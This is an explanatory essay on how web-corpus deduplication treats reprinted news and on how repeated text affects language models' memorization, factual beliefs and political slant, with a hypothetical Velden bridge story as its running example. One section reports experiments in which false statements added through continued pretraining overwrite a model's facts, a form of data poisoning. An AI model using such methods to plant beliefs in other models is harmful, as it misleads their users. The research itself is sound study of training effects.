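| Over 1,000 | 10 |

They chose the numbers by judgment and small experiments. They argue that a document that survives on the web for years is probably worth reading, so the number of copies is a rough sign of quality. This is doubtful for news, where a high count might mean that one page stayed online for a decade or that hundreds of papers ran the same agency story on the same morning. TxT360 could distinguish these cases because it also records how many snapshots the copies came from. One sample record lists 166 copies from 57 snapshots.

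Documents with 101 to 1,000 copies make up about 0.4% of K2-V2's training mix. The team found that clusters of 1,000 or more copies mostly contain standard text such as disclaimers and terms and conditions. Heavily reprinted news is therefore a tiny part of the mix, though it could still be a large part of what the model reads about a particular event. Some stories may also be repeated more than eight times. For pages that passed a further quality filter, the developers added a second version of the full text with questions and answers at the end.

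In *FineWeb2*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) object to these weights, arguing that the most copied documents are generally of lower quality and should be repeated less. They also point out that fixed cluster sizes don't transfer from a huge English corpus to a small one in another language. For their dataset, which covers more than a thousand languages other than English, they removed copies globally within each language, then checked what proportion of documents their quality filters rejected at each cluster size. They gave a weight of 10 to the size with the lowest rejection rate, 1 to every size with a rate above the corpus average, and intermediate weights to the rest.

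In French, the filters rejected documents with no copies and documents with very many copies at the highest rates. Most of the other languages checked showed a similar pattern, though the best range of copy counts varied with the size of the corpus. A moderately reprinted wire story might therefore get close to the maximum weight in one language and a low weight in another, for reasons unrelated to its accuracy or source.

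*Fine PT-PT Web* applies a similar idea to data with far more news. Vinagre, Guerra and colleagues (2026) built this corpus of European Portuguese from 71 collections in Portugal's national web archive, some of which save news sites every day. Deduplicating each collection separately reduced 731 million documents to 148 million. The researchers attribute the size of this drop to repeated crawling, particularly of news pages. They then gave each remaining document a weight that rises with the size of its duplicate cluster, but capped the weight for very large clusters, which they regard as a sign of spam or standard text. Trainers can choose whether to use the weights.

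### One story with 400 reprints

Suppose 400 outlets reprint the Velden story, another 60 rewrite it, and one local paper sends its own reporter to the bridge. The crawler saves each page once, over a period of ten snapshots, and MinHash finds all the reprints but none of the rewrites. A model would then meet each kind of article this many times:

| Treatment | Reprints | Rewrites | Independent report |
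|---|---|---|---|
| No deduplication | 400 | 60 | 1 |
| One copy per snapshot, as in FineWeb | 10 | 60 | 1 |
| One copy in the whole corpus | 1 | 60 | 1 |
| One copy, then TxT360 weights | 8 | 60 | 1 |

Without cleaning, 460 documents give the agency's version, compared with one that adds new reporting. Any of the three cleaning methods still leaves between 61 and 70 documents that give the agency's version. Most of these are rewrites, so the number of reprints to keep, which is disputed, hardly affects the total.

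These counts depend on the assumptions. If the crawler had saved the local paper's article in all ten snapshots, that article would count ten times in FineWeb, as often as the reprinted story, and five times under the TxT360 weights. If 5% of the reprints had escaped detection because they were heavily cut, 20 extra copies would remain, more than any of the three methods leaves by design.

Copies can also survive when developers split the documents into parts and clean each part separately. For the fully open model described in *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers first deleted all exact copies, which were 66% of the documents. They then split the remaining 12.7 billion documents into 32 parts and ran MinHash on each one separately. If all 400 reprints differed slightly and were scattered at random across the parts, about 32 would survive this stage, one in each part.

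### Repeated passages and reworded documents

Some newer methods look for repetition inside documents, such as a copied quotation in an otherwise original article. In the Tencent study *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much repetition remains in a web corpus after MinHash has removed near-duplicate documents. They split the text into roughly sentence-sized pieces. Pieces that occurred only once made up 43% of the text, and those that occurred more than 20 times made up 17%. The most repeated pieces were mainly menus, licences and advertisements. Less repeated ones included ordinary paragraphs, quotations and reposted passages.

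The number of copies their program keeps of a piece depends on how often the piece appears and how long it is. For a very short piece with *C* copies, it keeps about *C* × 0.97^(*C*−1), which rises to 12 or 13 when *C* is around 33 and then falls towards one. Longer pieces keep fewer copies, and a piece of 512 characters or more normally keeps one. A 200-character statement from Mayor Falk that appeared in 40 articles would stay in 8 of them. If it appeared in 400, it would stay in only one. The TxT360 weights do roughly the opposite, repeating a text more when it has more copies.

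Wang and colleagues trained 30-billion-parameter models on different versions of FineWeb-Edu, the part of FineWeb that a classifier rated as educational, and averaged their scores on eight benchmarks:

| Version of the corpus | Average score |
|---|---|
| No further deduplication | 51.89 |
| MinHash on whole documents | 51.51 |
| MinHash, then one copy of each repeated piece | 52.14 |
| MinHash, then copies kept by frequency and length | 52.90 |

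Keeping some repetition worked slightly better than removing all of it, and removing only near-duplicate documents worked slightly worse than removing nothing. These differences are all about a point or less, so repeating the training might well change the order.

Removing passages is particularly risky for news. Lee and colleagues warn that the words giving a source often recur across documents, so a program may delete only those words and leave the claim. A model would then train on the claim that a hay fever vaccine works well, without the phrase attributing it to the company selling the vaccine.

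*CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese company Meituan, also compares pages by meaning. It started with 184.9 billion saved pages from twelve years of Common Crawl. Exact matching cut these to 41.4 billion, quality filters to 23.3 billion, and MinHash to 8 billion. The last deduplication step used an embedding model, which converts a document into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. This step removed another 19%, leaving 6.4 billion.

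Similarity of meaning is an unreliable sign of copying. Li and colleagues found that even among the pairs with the most similar lists, 37.5% were not real duplicates. They therefore made the program require more than one match before removing a document. Each match adds 2 to 8 points to the document's score, depending on how close the match is, and the program removes the document only when the score reaches 10. This reduced the error rate for the closest matches to 28%.

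Of the methods described so far, this one has the best chance of removing rewrites. But an article about a widely covered event has many neighbours with similar meanings, and each adds points, whether it is a copy or independent reporting. The independent report from Velden could collect enough points to be removed with the rewrites. Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with pages such as salary calculators and tax tables, so it is unclear how their program treats news. The program also does not deliberately group articles by event, which would raise other difficulties.

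### What developers test, and what they publish

Developers chose among all these methods mainly by benchmark scores. FineWeb's eight benchmarks test common sense, school subjects and general knowledge. Li and colleagues used ten, including mathematics and reading comprehension, and Tang and colleagues also compared how well their models predicted text. None of these tests measures how favourably a model describes a government, a company or a policy, so a cleaning method could make a model more deferential to officials without changing any of the scores.

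Penedo and colleagues looked for bias in FineWeb's text but not in the models trained on it. They found, for instance, that words such as "man" and "christian" were overrepresented. *FineWeb2*, from the same group, lists as a limitation that its chosen tasks don't measure bias or diversity. Testing for attitudes would not require a new corpus, because Hugging Face has published the models from its FineWeb experiments, including the ones trained with different kinds of deduplication. Anyone could have them complete sentences about politicians or companies, though models of that size, with no post-training, might give answers too erratic to be useful.

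All of this describes corpora whose developers chose to publish their methods. Penedo and colleagues report that companies often treat such choices as "closely guarded trade secrets", and *K2-V2* describes the data behind leading models as increasingly a black box. Some older reports gave a few details, such as that OpenAI used MinHash for GPT-3 and DeepMind used it for Gopher. For most current commercial chatbots, outsiders don't know whether the developers removed copies within snapshots or across them, or whether they repeated the documents that remained. An auditor who finds that a chatbot favours some government or company therefore can't work out how many copies of that side's account it was trained on.

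## What repeated text does to a model in training

Every copy of a story left after cleaning adds to the training loss, the number that the training program reduces. Researchers have studied how the number of copies affects how well a model recites the text, how well it predicts other text, and the direction in which each document changes its parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. A few experiments also test whether a model can answer questions about facts in the repeated text. None of them measures attitudes or values.

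### Why the hundredth copy teaches less than the first

The loss at each position in a document is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. It is zero when *p* is 1 and grows as *p* falls. The training program adds up these losses over the whole corpus, so a story that appears *n* times contributes *n* times its loss. Two hundred copies of the agency's story about the Velden bridge therefore add the same amount to the total as one copy with its loss multiplied by 200.

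The effect of that weight shrinks as the model learns the story. Training pushes up the model's score for the correct token with a strength proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives that token. If the model gives "cracks" a probability of 20%, 1 − *p* is 0.8. At 98%, it is 0.02, so the push is one-fortieth as strong. After that, more copies mainly keep the model from forgetting the story while it trains on other text.

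Extra copies still affect what a model learns when accounts conflict. Suppose 200 articles blame a bridge closure on "cracks", one blames "flooding", and the preceding words are identical in all of them. The combined loss is lowest when the model gives "cracks" a probability of 200/201, or about 99.5%. With one article on each side, that probability would be 50%. Real articles differ in their preceding words, so a model can also learn that one local paper blames flooding while other outlets blame cracks. This calculation covers only the model's predictions of article text, which may differ from its answer when someone asks why the bridge closed.

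### How many copies it takes

In 2021 Lee and colleagues had a model with 1.5 billion parameters generate text without a prompt, and found that over 1% of its tokens were in passages copied word for word from the training data. Deduplicating the training data cut that rate by about 90%. The most extreme repetition they reported was a 61-word sentence about wedding design that appeared 61,036 times in the C4 dataset.

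In 2022, Carlini and colleagues found that memorization rises with the logarithm of the number of copies, so going from 10 copies to 100 adds about as much as going from 1 to 10 (summarised in *Merlin*, 2026). The same year, Kandpal and colleagues found that the privacy risk from duplicates grows faster than the number of duplicates, according to *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026). The two groups measured memorization differently, so their curves aren't directly comparable. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) again found logarithmic growth for repeated book passages under ordinary training, but the growth eventually levelled off.

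In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of repetition from that of easily predicted wording by randomly choosing how often each text appeared. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text, into which they inserted book passages, biographies, chat logs and test questions. Each inserted text appeared 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They used Wikipedia passages about recent events as stand-ins for news articles.

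The 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller corpus got measurably better at predicting a Wikipedia passage after four copies, but its ability to recite such passages improved detectably only at 16. A news story with four surviving copies could therefore change a similar model without a recitation test detecting the change.

The same number of copies had less effect in the larger *Hubble* corpus, so a text's share of the corpus matters as well as the number of copies. Judged by share alone, a single news story would seem insignificant in a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, the size of FineWeb. Such a corpus is 150 times as large as the smaller *Hubble* corpus, so 200 copies of a story would make up the same share of it as 1.3 copies would in the smaller one. But bigger models memorize text after fewer repetitions, according to Wei and colleagues and to earlier research cited in *FictionalQA*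 (2025). Leading commercial models are probably both much larger and trained on much more text, and nobody has shown how these two effects balance at that scale.

How much a model memorizes also depends on when it sees the repeated text. Wei and colleagues found that a finished model had not retained texts inserted only during the first quarter of training, but that inserting them only during the last quarter led to more memorization than spreading the copies over the whole run. Shuffling a corpus spreads the copies of a wire story throughout training. If a developer instead adds a batch of recent news at the end, the model probably memorizes the reprints in that batch more strongly.

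A model can seldom recall a text word for word after training on a single copy. *Position* (2026), which reviews this research, notes that apparent exceptions are often templates or common patterns that the model can reconstruct.

### Copies with small changes

Newspapers usually alter agency copy a little, so exact copies account for only part of the effect of reprinted news. In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) measured how much an altered copy contributes to memorization of the original. They generated 100-token passages, made altered versions, mixed both into other text, and trained four existing models further on the result. They then tested how well the models' probabilities revealed which original passages had been in the training text, and calculated how many exact copies would have produced the same result.

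| Change to the passage | Effect of one altered copy, in exact copies |
|---|---|
| One random token inserted between blocks of 20 | 0.83 |
| 10 tokens replaced | 0.60–0.65 |
| Order reversed for 10% of token pairs | about 0.53 |
| Whole passage paraphrased by a language model | 0.13–0.34 |
| 50 tokens replaced | 0.13–0.19 |

A reprint with a new credit and a few changed words falls near the top of this table, so light editing does little to stop a model memorizing the agency's text. Paraphrasing reduces memorization much more. Among the paraphrases, GPT-4o's kept the most of the original wording and contributed the most to memorization. Replacing 15 of the 100 tokens at random badly damages the meaning, but the resulting copy still scored 0.43, higher than any paraphrase.

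Shilov and colleagues conclude that this kind of memory depends mostly on shared tokens and only slightly on shared meaning. By their figures, a model would memorize the agency's wording as well from 60 rewrites of the Velden story as from 8 to 20 exact reprints. This estimate is rough because journalists may reword a story more thoroughly than a chatbot does.

Models may learn facts better from rewrites than from reprints. Wei and colleagues trained another set of models on paraphrases of the same biographies. They gave each model only a person's name and tested whether it could supply details such as the person's university. At high copy counts, the 8-billion-parameter model did better after training on paraphrases than on exact copies. Exact repetition had apparently tied the details to one string of words, which made them harder to retrieve in a new context.

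Varied wording seems to help a model use what is in its training data, though not reliably. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), training on items with the same meaning as a benchmark's questions raised accuracy on that benchmark by up to 22 percentage points, while accuracy on a comparison benchmark stayed flat. But the *Hubble* models failed to answer exam questions that had appeared in paraphrased form in their pretraining data.

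For news, this means that removing reprints but not rewrites from the training data could leave a model much less able to reproduce an agency's story word for word, but still able to give the agency's version of events.

### What heavy repetition costs

Repetition can also make a model worse at predicting text it hasn't seen. In 2022 Hernandez and colleagues repeated a small part of the training data and found that a moderate number of repeats did the most damage. They expressed the damage as a loss of parameters, since a model trained on the repeated data performed like a smaller one. They trained all their models on the same amount of text, so the large ones were undertrained by later standards.

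Chudnovsky and colleagues updated the experiment, using models with 34 million to 344 million parameters and matching the amount of text to each model's size. In every run with repetition, 10% of the training tokens came from repeated documents. The researchers varied whether these tokens came from a large pool of documents repeated a few times or a small pool repeated very often. The smallest model did worst with about 1,400 repeats of a 50,000-token pool, and the largest did worst with about 155 repeats of a 4.5-million-token pool.

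At its worst, repetition raised the loss on new text by between 1.0% and 4.2%. Extra computation reduces loss only slowly, so even this small increase cancels the benefit of a lot of computation. The largest model did no better than one trained without repetition on 67% of the computing power. "Destroys" is a strong word for an effect of this size. The 67% figure also depends on a curve fitted to only six training runs, and the researchers ran each setting only once. The basic pattern is better supported because it appeared at every model size.

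A moderate number of repeats harms a model most. A model can memorize a tiny pool of text repeated many times without much effect on anything else, and a large pool repeated two or three times is nearly as good as new text. Between these extremes, the pool takes up a lot of the model's capacity and is repeated often enough to distort the model's predictions.

Chudnovsky and colleagues reproduced the pattern in linear regression, a much simpler statistical model, and their derivation helps explain how reprints differ from independent reports. Their regression includes only some of the factors that determine an outcome, so each example contains an error due to the missing factors. The errors in *r* independent examples partly cancel, so the variance of their sum grows in proportion to *r*, but *r* copies of one example repeat the same error, so the variance grows with *r*². The typical size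 of the combined error is the square root of the variance, so 100 independent examples produce 10 times the error of one example, and 100 copies produce 100 times.

If the analogy holds for language models, one reporter's mistakes and odd word choices average out across a hundred independent reports but not across a hundred reprints. A bias shared by all the reporters would not average out in either case.

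The measured damage has little bearing on news. No single story makes up anywhere near 10% of a corpus. The inserted texts in *Hubble* made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus, and Wei and colleagues found no decline in the models' general abilities. Loss also measures only how well a model predicts text, so a higher loss doesn't show whose side the model would take.

### When different words have the same effect

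The memorization results suggest that a thorough rewrite has much less effect on a model than a reprint. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt that this holds for larger models, based on measurements of gradients. A document's gradient has one number for each of the model's parameters, describing how the loss on that document changes as that parameter changes. Training moves the parameters in the direction opposite to the gradient to reduce the loss. If two documents have gradients that point the same way, training on either has a similar effect.

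The researchers took 1,000 documents from the educational part of FineWeb and made altered versions by translating them into Chinese, French and German, capitalising every other letter, deleting 5% of the words or scrambling 5% of the characters. They then compared each document's gradient with the gradients of its altered versions and of unrelated English documents.

In small models, a document's gradient was often no more similar to its translation's gradient than to that of an unrelated English text, because the gradients mainly reflected language and spelling. In more capable models, the translation's gradient was consistently the more similar one, and the similarity grew during training. So when the Slovenian Press Agency reports a story that first appeared in German, a capable model may treat the two texts partly as repetition.

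Kazdan and colleagues represent the similarity by ρ, the share of the variation among gradients that comes from a document's meaning rather than its wording. Their model implies that the combined push from *n* differently worded documents with one meaning is √(*n*(1 + ρ(*n* − 1))) times the push from a single document, leaving aside the average push that all text has in common. For 500 documents, the multiple is about 22 if ρ is 0, 160 if it is 0.1, and 500 if it is 1. These values of ρ are only illustrations, but they show that even weak similarity makes the combined push much larger when a story has hundreds of versions. The formula applies to a model at one moment in training, and the push weakens as the model learns the content.

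Larger corpora also contain disproportionately more of this repetition. Kazdan and colleagues compared documents by meaning in samples of up to 100 million and found that, even after deduplication, the frequency of close matches rose faster than the trend in smaller samples predicted. The most capable models, which seem to be the most sensitive to shared meaning, are therefore likely to be trained on the most repetition.

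### Counting meanings instead of documents

To describe how concentrated a corpus is, Kazdan and colleagues use an effective count of meanings:

K_eff = 1/Σw²

Here *w* is the share of the corpus with a given meaning, and the sum runs over all meanings. Σw² is the chance that two documents drawn at random have the same meaning. If 1,000 meanings have equal shares, K_eff is 1,000.

Suppose a news collection covers 1,000 events, each treated as one meaning. One event has 500 articles and the other 999 have one each, for a total of 1,499. The largest event's share is 500/1,499, or 33.4%, and its square is 0.1113. The squares of the other 999 shares add only 0.0004. The total is 0.1117, so K_eff is about 9. By this measure, the collection is as concentrated as one that covers nine events equally. If cleaning reduced the 500 articles to 60 rewrites, K_eff would rise to about 244, still far below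 1,000.

The calculation simplifies the news, because articles about one event don't all have the same meaning. The independent report from Velden, for example, overlaps only partly with the agency's version. The model can also learn from the other 991 events, which are still in the corpus, so K_eff doesn't mean that it learns only nine things.

News also makes K_eff harder to estimate in a real corpus, where nobody knows the shares. Kazdan and colleagues infer it from how closely each document in a sample resembles its nearest neighbour, using an approximation that assumes no single meaning is very common. They warn that the approximation can overstate repetition when that assumption fails. In the example above, for an article in a random sample of 50, the approximation gives a chance of over 99% that another article in the sample covers the same event, when the true chance is about 36%.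 A corpus dominated by a few very large stories therefore needs the exact formula, which requires some way of grouping articles by event.

K_eff measures only concentration, so it would be about 9 whether the 500 articles praised the Velden council or condemned it. It also depends on what one counts. A thousand articles about a thousand different crimes have a K_eff of 1,000 by event, but if they all rewrite releases from the same police press office, their K_eff by source is 1. The count by source might be more informative about a model's attitude towards the police.

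No one has yet tested whether documents with the same meaning harm a large model the way exact copies would. Kazdan and colleagues could not afford to train models with billions of parameters, so they trained models of 34 million to 344 million parameters on exact repeats, drawn from pools of 100,000 to 100 million documents. Small pools hardly hurt the smallest models, but the penalty grew quickly with model size. They then inferred from their gradient results that repeated meanings would act like repeated documents in more capable models. Their gradient tests used translations and light noise, not rewrites by journalists or separate articles about one event.

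This conflicts less with the findings of Shilov and colleagues than it first seems to, because a German translation could push a model's parameters in much the same direction as the English original and still barely help it recite the English sentence. Shilov and colleagues also tested small models during brief further training, and they say the balance between wording and meaning may differ in larger models trained from scratch.

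### From recitation to attitudes

The chat logs in *Hubble* come closest to testing whether a model absorbs something that a repeated text implies but does not state. Each log was a conversation written to fit a persona (a short description of a character), and Wei and colleagues gave the speakers random usernames. The models memorized the logs, but when asked which of ten personas belonged to a username, they did little better than chance. When asked which of ten usernames belonged to a persona, their best result was 34%, after 64 copies of the log, compared with 10% for guessing.

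A model can memorize a conversation and still do poorly when asked what the speaker is like. This result is an imperfect guide to attitudes, because linking a persona to a random username is a factual task, and an attitude might affect a model's answers broadly without any such link. The large difference between the two versions of the question also suggests that one test format can miss what another finds.

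A story may still have influenced a model that can't recite it. Four copies of a text changed the *Hubble* model's predictions before recitation improved, and an attitude need not come from any one story. A huge corpus dilutes the influence of each story, but it doesn't weaken a habit that a million stories share, such as giving the official explanation first and the residents' complaint last. Removing reprints would do little to weaken such a habit unless the reprinted stories showed it more often than the rest.

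A commercial model that reproduces long passages from agency stories, beyond what easily predicted phrases would explain, has almost certainly trained on them, probably in many copies. An auditor could use memorization tests this way to choose which institutions to ask the model about. To find out whether that training changed the model's answers, researchers would have to control the number of copies. The *Hubble* design would suit this well. Researchers could write favourable and critical stories about invented councils, companies and police forces, randomly assign each story between 0 and 256 copies in the training data, and then ask the model to assess those institutions.

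## Experiments on repeated claims and repeated viewpoints

Nobody appears to have run that experiment with invented councils and companies. Researchers have instead varied four things that reprinting can affect: copy count (how many times the same text appears), share (the proportion of the training text that takes one side), wording, and slant (which side the text favours). In real news these tend to change together. When two hundred papers reprint the agency's story about the Velden bridge, they add copies and also raise the share of text that gives the mayor's explanation. The experiments mostly vary these factors separately, so each covers only part of what a reprint does.

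### When false statements compete with true ones

Developers often update a finished model through continued pretraining, further training on new text with the same next-token objective. An update on recent news would include any reprints in it. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) tested whether false statements in such an update can replace facts a model has already learned.

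They took 52 well-established facts and gave each one a plausible false rival. The fastest animal became the tiger instead of the cheetah, for example, and the capital of France became Marseille. Both versions of each fact appeared in many wordings and several styles, including forum posts, encyclopedia entries and news reports. One of the news items announced a street hockey tournament and mentioned in passing that hockey players hit a rubber ball, when the right answer is a puck. The researchers then continued the pretraining of four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters, on nothing but these statements, and changed the proportion that were false:

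| False share of the training statements | Answers that were false |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | Over 55%, up to about 64% |

Another 25–35% of the answers were unclear or matched neither version. If that share was about 30% in every condition, false answers made up roughly 10%, 43% and 80–90% of the rest. These percentages are close to the shares of false statements in the training text, and to those expected from the loss calculation for conflicting accounts.

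The experiment varied the share of statements that were false and measured the models' beliefs. It is weak evidence about exact reprints, because the false statements came in many wordings, but it suggests that their number matters less than their share. The training settings imply several hundred statements about each fact, so even at a 10% share the models trained on dozens of false ones, which had little effect alongside nine times as many true ones. Two hundred reprints of an error might therefore change very little if the subject is famous, but they could make up nearly all the training data about an obscure bridge.

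A model would keep preferring the true answer for a long stretch of training, then switch quickly to the false one. Common, concrete facts were easier to overturn than specialised ones. The change carried over only partly to Russian. Models increasingly gave the false answer to questions in English, but more often gave an unclear answer to the same questions in Russian.

With only 52 facts and no other text to train on, the models also deteriorated. Early in training, they could justify their false answers fluently. After more than 1,000 of the 12,000 training steps, they still gave the false answers, but their justifications broke down into fragments and loops. Their scores on a test of common sense also fell sharply. A real news update would contain far more varied text, and developers usually mix in older material, so the same share of false statements might have less effect.

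Churina and colleagues also ran two benchmarks, one on truthfulness and one on people's preferences for helpful and harmless replies. Six of the eight comparisons with the original models showed no significant change. This is weak evidence that a model's beliefs can change without altering its broader priorities, since an error about hockey pucks would be unlikely to alter them anyway.

### Eleven copies against one

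Metales and colleagues directly varied how many copies of a claim a model trained on. They trained a small model on a simulated 30-day stream of news reports, in which a false claim appeared in one original report and ten word-for-word copies. In one version of the experiment, the model trained on all eleven reports. In the other, it trained on the claim only when the first report arrived.

The student model was a version of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters that had already been through post-training. The researchers kept its original parameters fixed and trained a small set of added ones. Each claim was one short sentence, such as the statement that Ta Tasken was born in the city of Lima, and only the final word or words counted towards the loss. The stream contained 400 true facts about invented people, 100 real changes to facts the model knew, and 171 lies. About half of the lies concerned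 invented people, and the rest contradicted facts the model knew.

| Training rule | Lies about invented people absorbed | Lies about known facts absorbed |
|---|---|---|
| Every report | 86% | 100% |
| First report only | 83% | 98% |

Ten extra copies made almost no difference. The gap for invented people was 2.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 7.1, based on three runs. The results for true facts also suggest that repetition had little effect. Most of these facts appeared in far fewer reports than the lies did, and the student still learned 82% of them under either rule.

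This does not show that a model learns as much from reading a wire story once as from reading it eleven times, because the model trained on even a single report more than once. Each round of training combined 16 reports with 32 earlier claims and ran through 128 examples in total, so a new claim would come up two or three times on average in its first round and could return later among the replayed claims. Training on the last words of a short sentence also teaches a fact much more efficiently than training on a 400-word article in which those words are a tiny part of the loss. The student had probably learned most of what it was going to learn by the time the copies arrived.

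The training text also contained little that contradicted the lies. Nothing in it gave Ta Tasken a different birthplace, and the student did not train on restatements of the known facts that the lies contradicted. Churina and colleagues mixed conflicting true and false statements in the same training text, and the balance between them mattered a great deal. Extra copies of a claim the model has already learned may well add little when nothing contradicts it, but still make the model more likely to favor it over a conflicting claim. Neither experiment tested exact reprints of a claim alongside a conflicting one.

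### Reprints, rewrites and explainers

Some experiments hold the facts constant and change the wording. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography had six sentences, with details such as a birth date, a university and an employer. They then trained the models on questions and answers about half the people and tested them on questions about the other half.

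The experiment tested whether varying the wording and sentence order of the biographies affected how well models could use the facts they had memorized. When each person had only one version of the biography, the models could reproduce the text but answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. With five wordings per person and the sentences shuffled, they answered more than 96% correctly. These averages come from a follow-up that is also called *Physics of Language Models* (2023).

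Allen-Zhu and Li examined the models' internal states to find the reason. In a fixed text, the employer always follows the same birth date, birthplace and university, so a model can predict it from all of those words together, but a question includes only the person's name. When the wording and order vary between versions, the name is the only dependable clue, so the model stores the details with it.

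A model trained on a large web corpus can probably still answer questions about a story that exists only as reprints, although this result alone would suggest that it can only recite the story. Two further results support this. When some people had varied biographies, accuracy also rose for the people who had only one. When the researchers mixed questions and answers about half of the people into the original training, accuracy on the other half reached 86.6% even with a single version of each biography. The web is full of varied biographies and of questions with answers, so a model probably learns from other material how to retrieve facts that appear in only one form.

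In 2024 Chang and colleagues reported the opposite, that models learned invented facts less well from paraphrases than from exact copies. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training*, offer an explanation for the disagreement. They took 36 computer science papers, court opinions and medical case reports that the Olmo 2 models had never seen, and fed them into 100 consecutive training steps. Some models trained on exact copies, and some on the original together with nine paraphrases. Every version used the same number of tokens about the documents.

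Exact copies improved performance for about 20 exposures, after which it levelled off and then fell sharply because the model had begun to fit the particular text too closely. Paraphrases kept improving it for about 40. This advantage appeared only in models with at least 7 billion parameters, and only when the batch size, the number of text sequences processed before each adjustment to the model, was small. In a large batch, other text dilutes the repeated document, so the model does not fit it too closely even without paraphrases. Allen-Zhu and Li found that paraphrases helped with a batch size of 96, while Chang and colleagues found that they did harm with a batch size of 2,048.

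Lee, Huang and colleagues also had a language model turn each document into a blog post, a textbook chapter, and questions and answers. These kept the underlying knowledge but explained it differently. The most relevant results for pretraining come from a 7-billion-parameter model that resumed its original training, with a batch of 1,024. The researchers tested it with multiple-choice questions, some on facts stated in the documents and some on conclusions that a reader would have to draw:

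| Added training text | Stated facts | Unstated conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| Exact copies | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| Original and nine paraphrases | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Original, paraphrases and new genres | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| New genres only | 42.3% | 50.9% |

With only 322 questions of the second kind, gaps of a point or two in that column are too small to be meaningful. The gain of seven to nine points from the new genres is less likely to be noise. The model trained only on new genres was worse than the model trained on exact copies at completing sentences in nearly the original wording, but better at choosing the right answer.

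A newspaper's quick rewrite of a news agency story resembles one of the paraphrases, and under conditions like those of real pretraining, models learned about as much from the paraphrases as from exact copies. Texts in the new genres are more like an explainer, a column or a reader's question about the same event. If news works the same way, a model would learn more from twenty explainers based on a press release than from twenty reprints of it with the same total length. Most deduplication would leave the explainers in the corpus, so it would do little to reduce what the model learns from them.

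There is less evidence for ordinary writing. Lee, Huang and colleagues had enough human-written material for only two documents. All their experiments also measured knowledge rather than values. An explainer might teach a model what a police force said about an arrest without making the model more likely to treat the police as trustworthy.

### Partisan news and partisan posts

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, ran an early experiment on attitudes. They continued the pretraining of two older models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six collections of text that differed in slant and type of source but were about the same size. Three contained news from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The other three came from left-leaning, right-leaning and non-political forums on the discussion site Reddit. The researchers removed text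 that a classifier judged hateful.

To measure the result, the researchers used the political compass test, a popular questionnaire of 62 statements that gives a social and an economic score, each from −10 to 10. Higher scores are more conservative or right-wing. RoBERTa fills gaps in text, so they had it complete a sentence of the form "I ... with this statement" and compared the probabilities of words such as "agree" and "oppose". GPT-2 wrote short responses, which another model classified as agreeing or disagreeing.

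Both models generally moved in the direction of the text. The largest change was in RoBERTa's social score, which went from 2.97 to −3.03 after training on left-leaning Reddit posts. Most changes were small, and news had a weaker effect than Reddit on social questions:

| Text used to train RoBERTa further | Average change in social score | Average change in economic score |
|---|---|---|
| News | 0.64 | 0.90 |
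| Reddit | 1.60 | 0.61 |

Feng and colleagues suggest that this is because news covers the economy more and Reddit's political forums argue more about social issues. News articles may also state opinions less openly than posts do, in which case a reprinted news report would influence attitudes less than a reprinted column.

The same researchers came close to testing repetition when they examined whether someone could deliberately build an extremely partisan model. They trained RoBERTa on more partisan text and for more epochs. An epoch is one pass through the collection, so each extra epoch repeats every article once. The economic scores stayed near the centre, and the social scores moved somewhat but did not approach either extreme. Repeating a slanted collection did not keep making these models more partisan.

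This is the most direct evidence available on repetition and attitudes, but it is limited. RoBERTa is very small by current standards and cannot hold a conversation. The political compass test has vague statements and a Western focus, as Feng and colleagues acknowledge. Extra epochs also repeat every document equally, so they do not change the balance between careful and crude arguments for the same side. Reprinting, by contrast, repeats some accounts and leaves competing ones at a single copy.

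The slant affected how the models performed a task. The researchers fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa to detect misinformation, using the same labelled examples for each. The version trained on left-leaning news was stricter with false claims from right-leaning outlets and more lenient with those from left-leaning ones, and the version trained on right-leaning news showed the reverse. Overall accuracy differed by only about two percentage points. A tendency to judge one side's claims more harshly is closer to a value than agreement with a questionnaire, although the experiment covered one kind of judgment.

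### Political content in open corpora

Feng and colleagues chose the slant of their text, while Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) measured the slant of existing corpora and compared it with the opinions of the models trained on them. Their paper, *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, covers Olmo 3, Falcon2 and Pythia, which all have public training data. They did not vary the training data, so their results are correlations.

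Researchers sampled about 145,000 to 474,000 documents from each dataset and had two language models label each one as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. In Olmo 3's main pretraining corpus, 3.84% were left-leaning and 2.17% right-leaning, a ratio of about 1.8 to 1. Across all the datasets, including those for post-training, left-leaning documents were 1.7 to 6.3 times as common as right-leaning ones. The labelling models missed more left-leaning news articles than right-leaning ones, so the true ratios may be higher.

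News contributed to the imbalance. Across 94 leading American news outlets, politically slanted documents from left-leaning outlets made up 1.09% of Olmo 3's main corpus, and those from right-leaning outlets made up 0.20%. This is partly because 74 of the 94 outlets were classified as left-leaning. The researchers did not record how many documents were copies or rewrites of others, so it is unclear whether the larger figure reflects more separate reports or the same reports published in more places.

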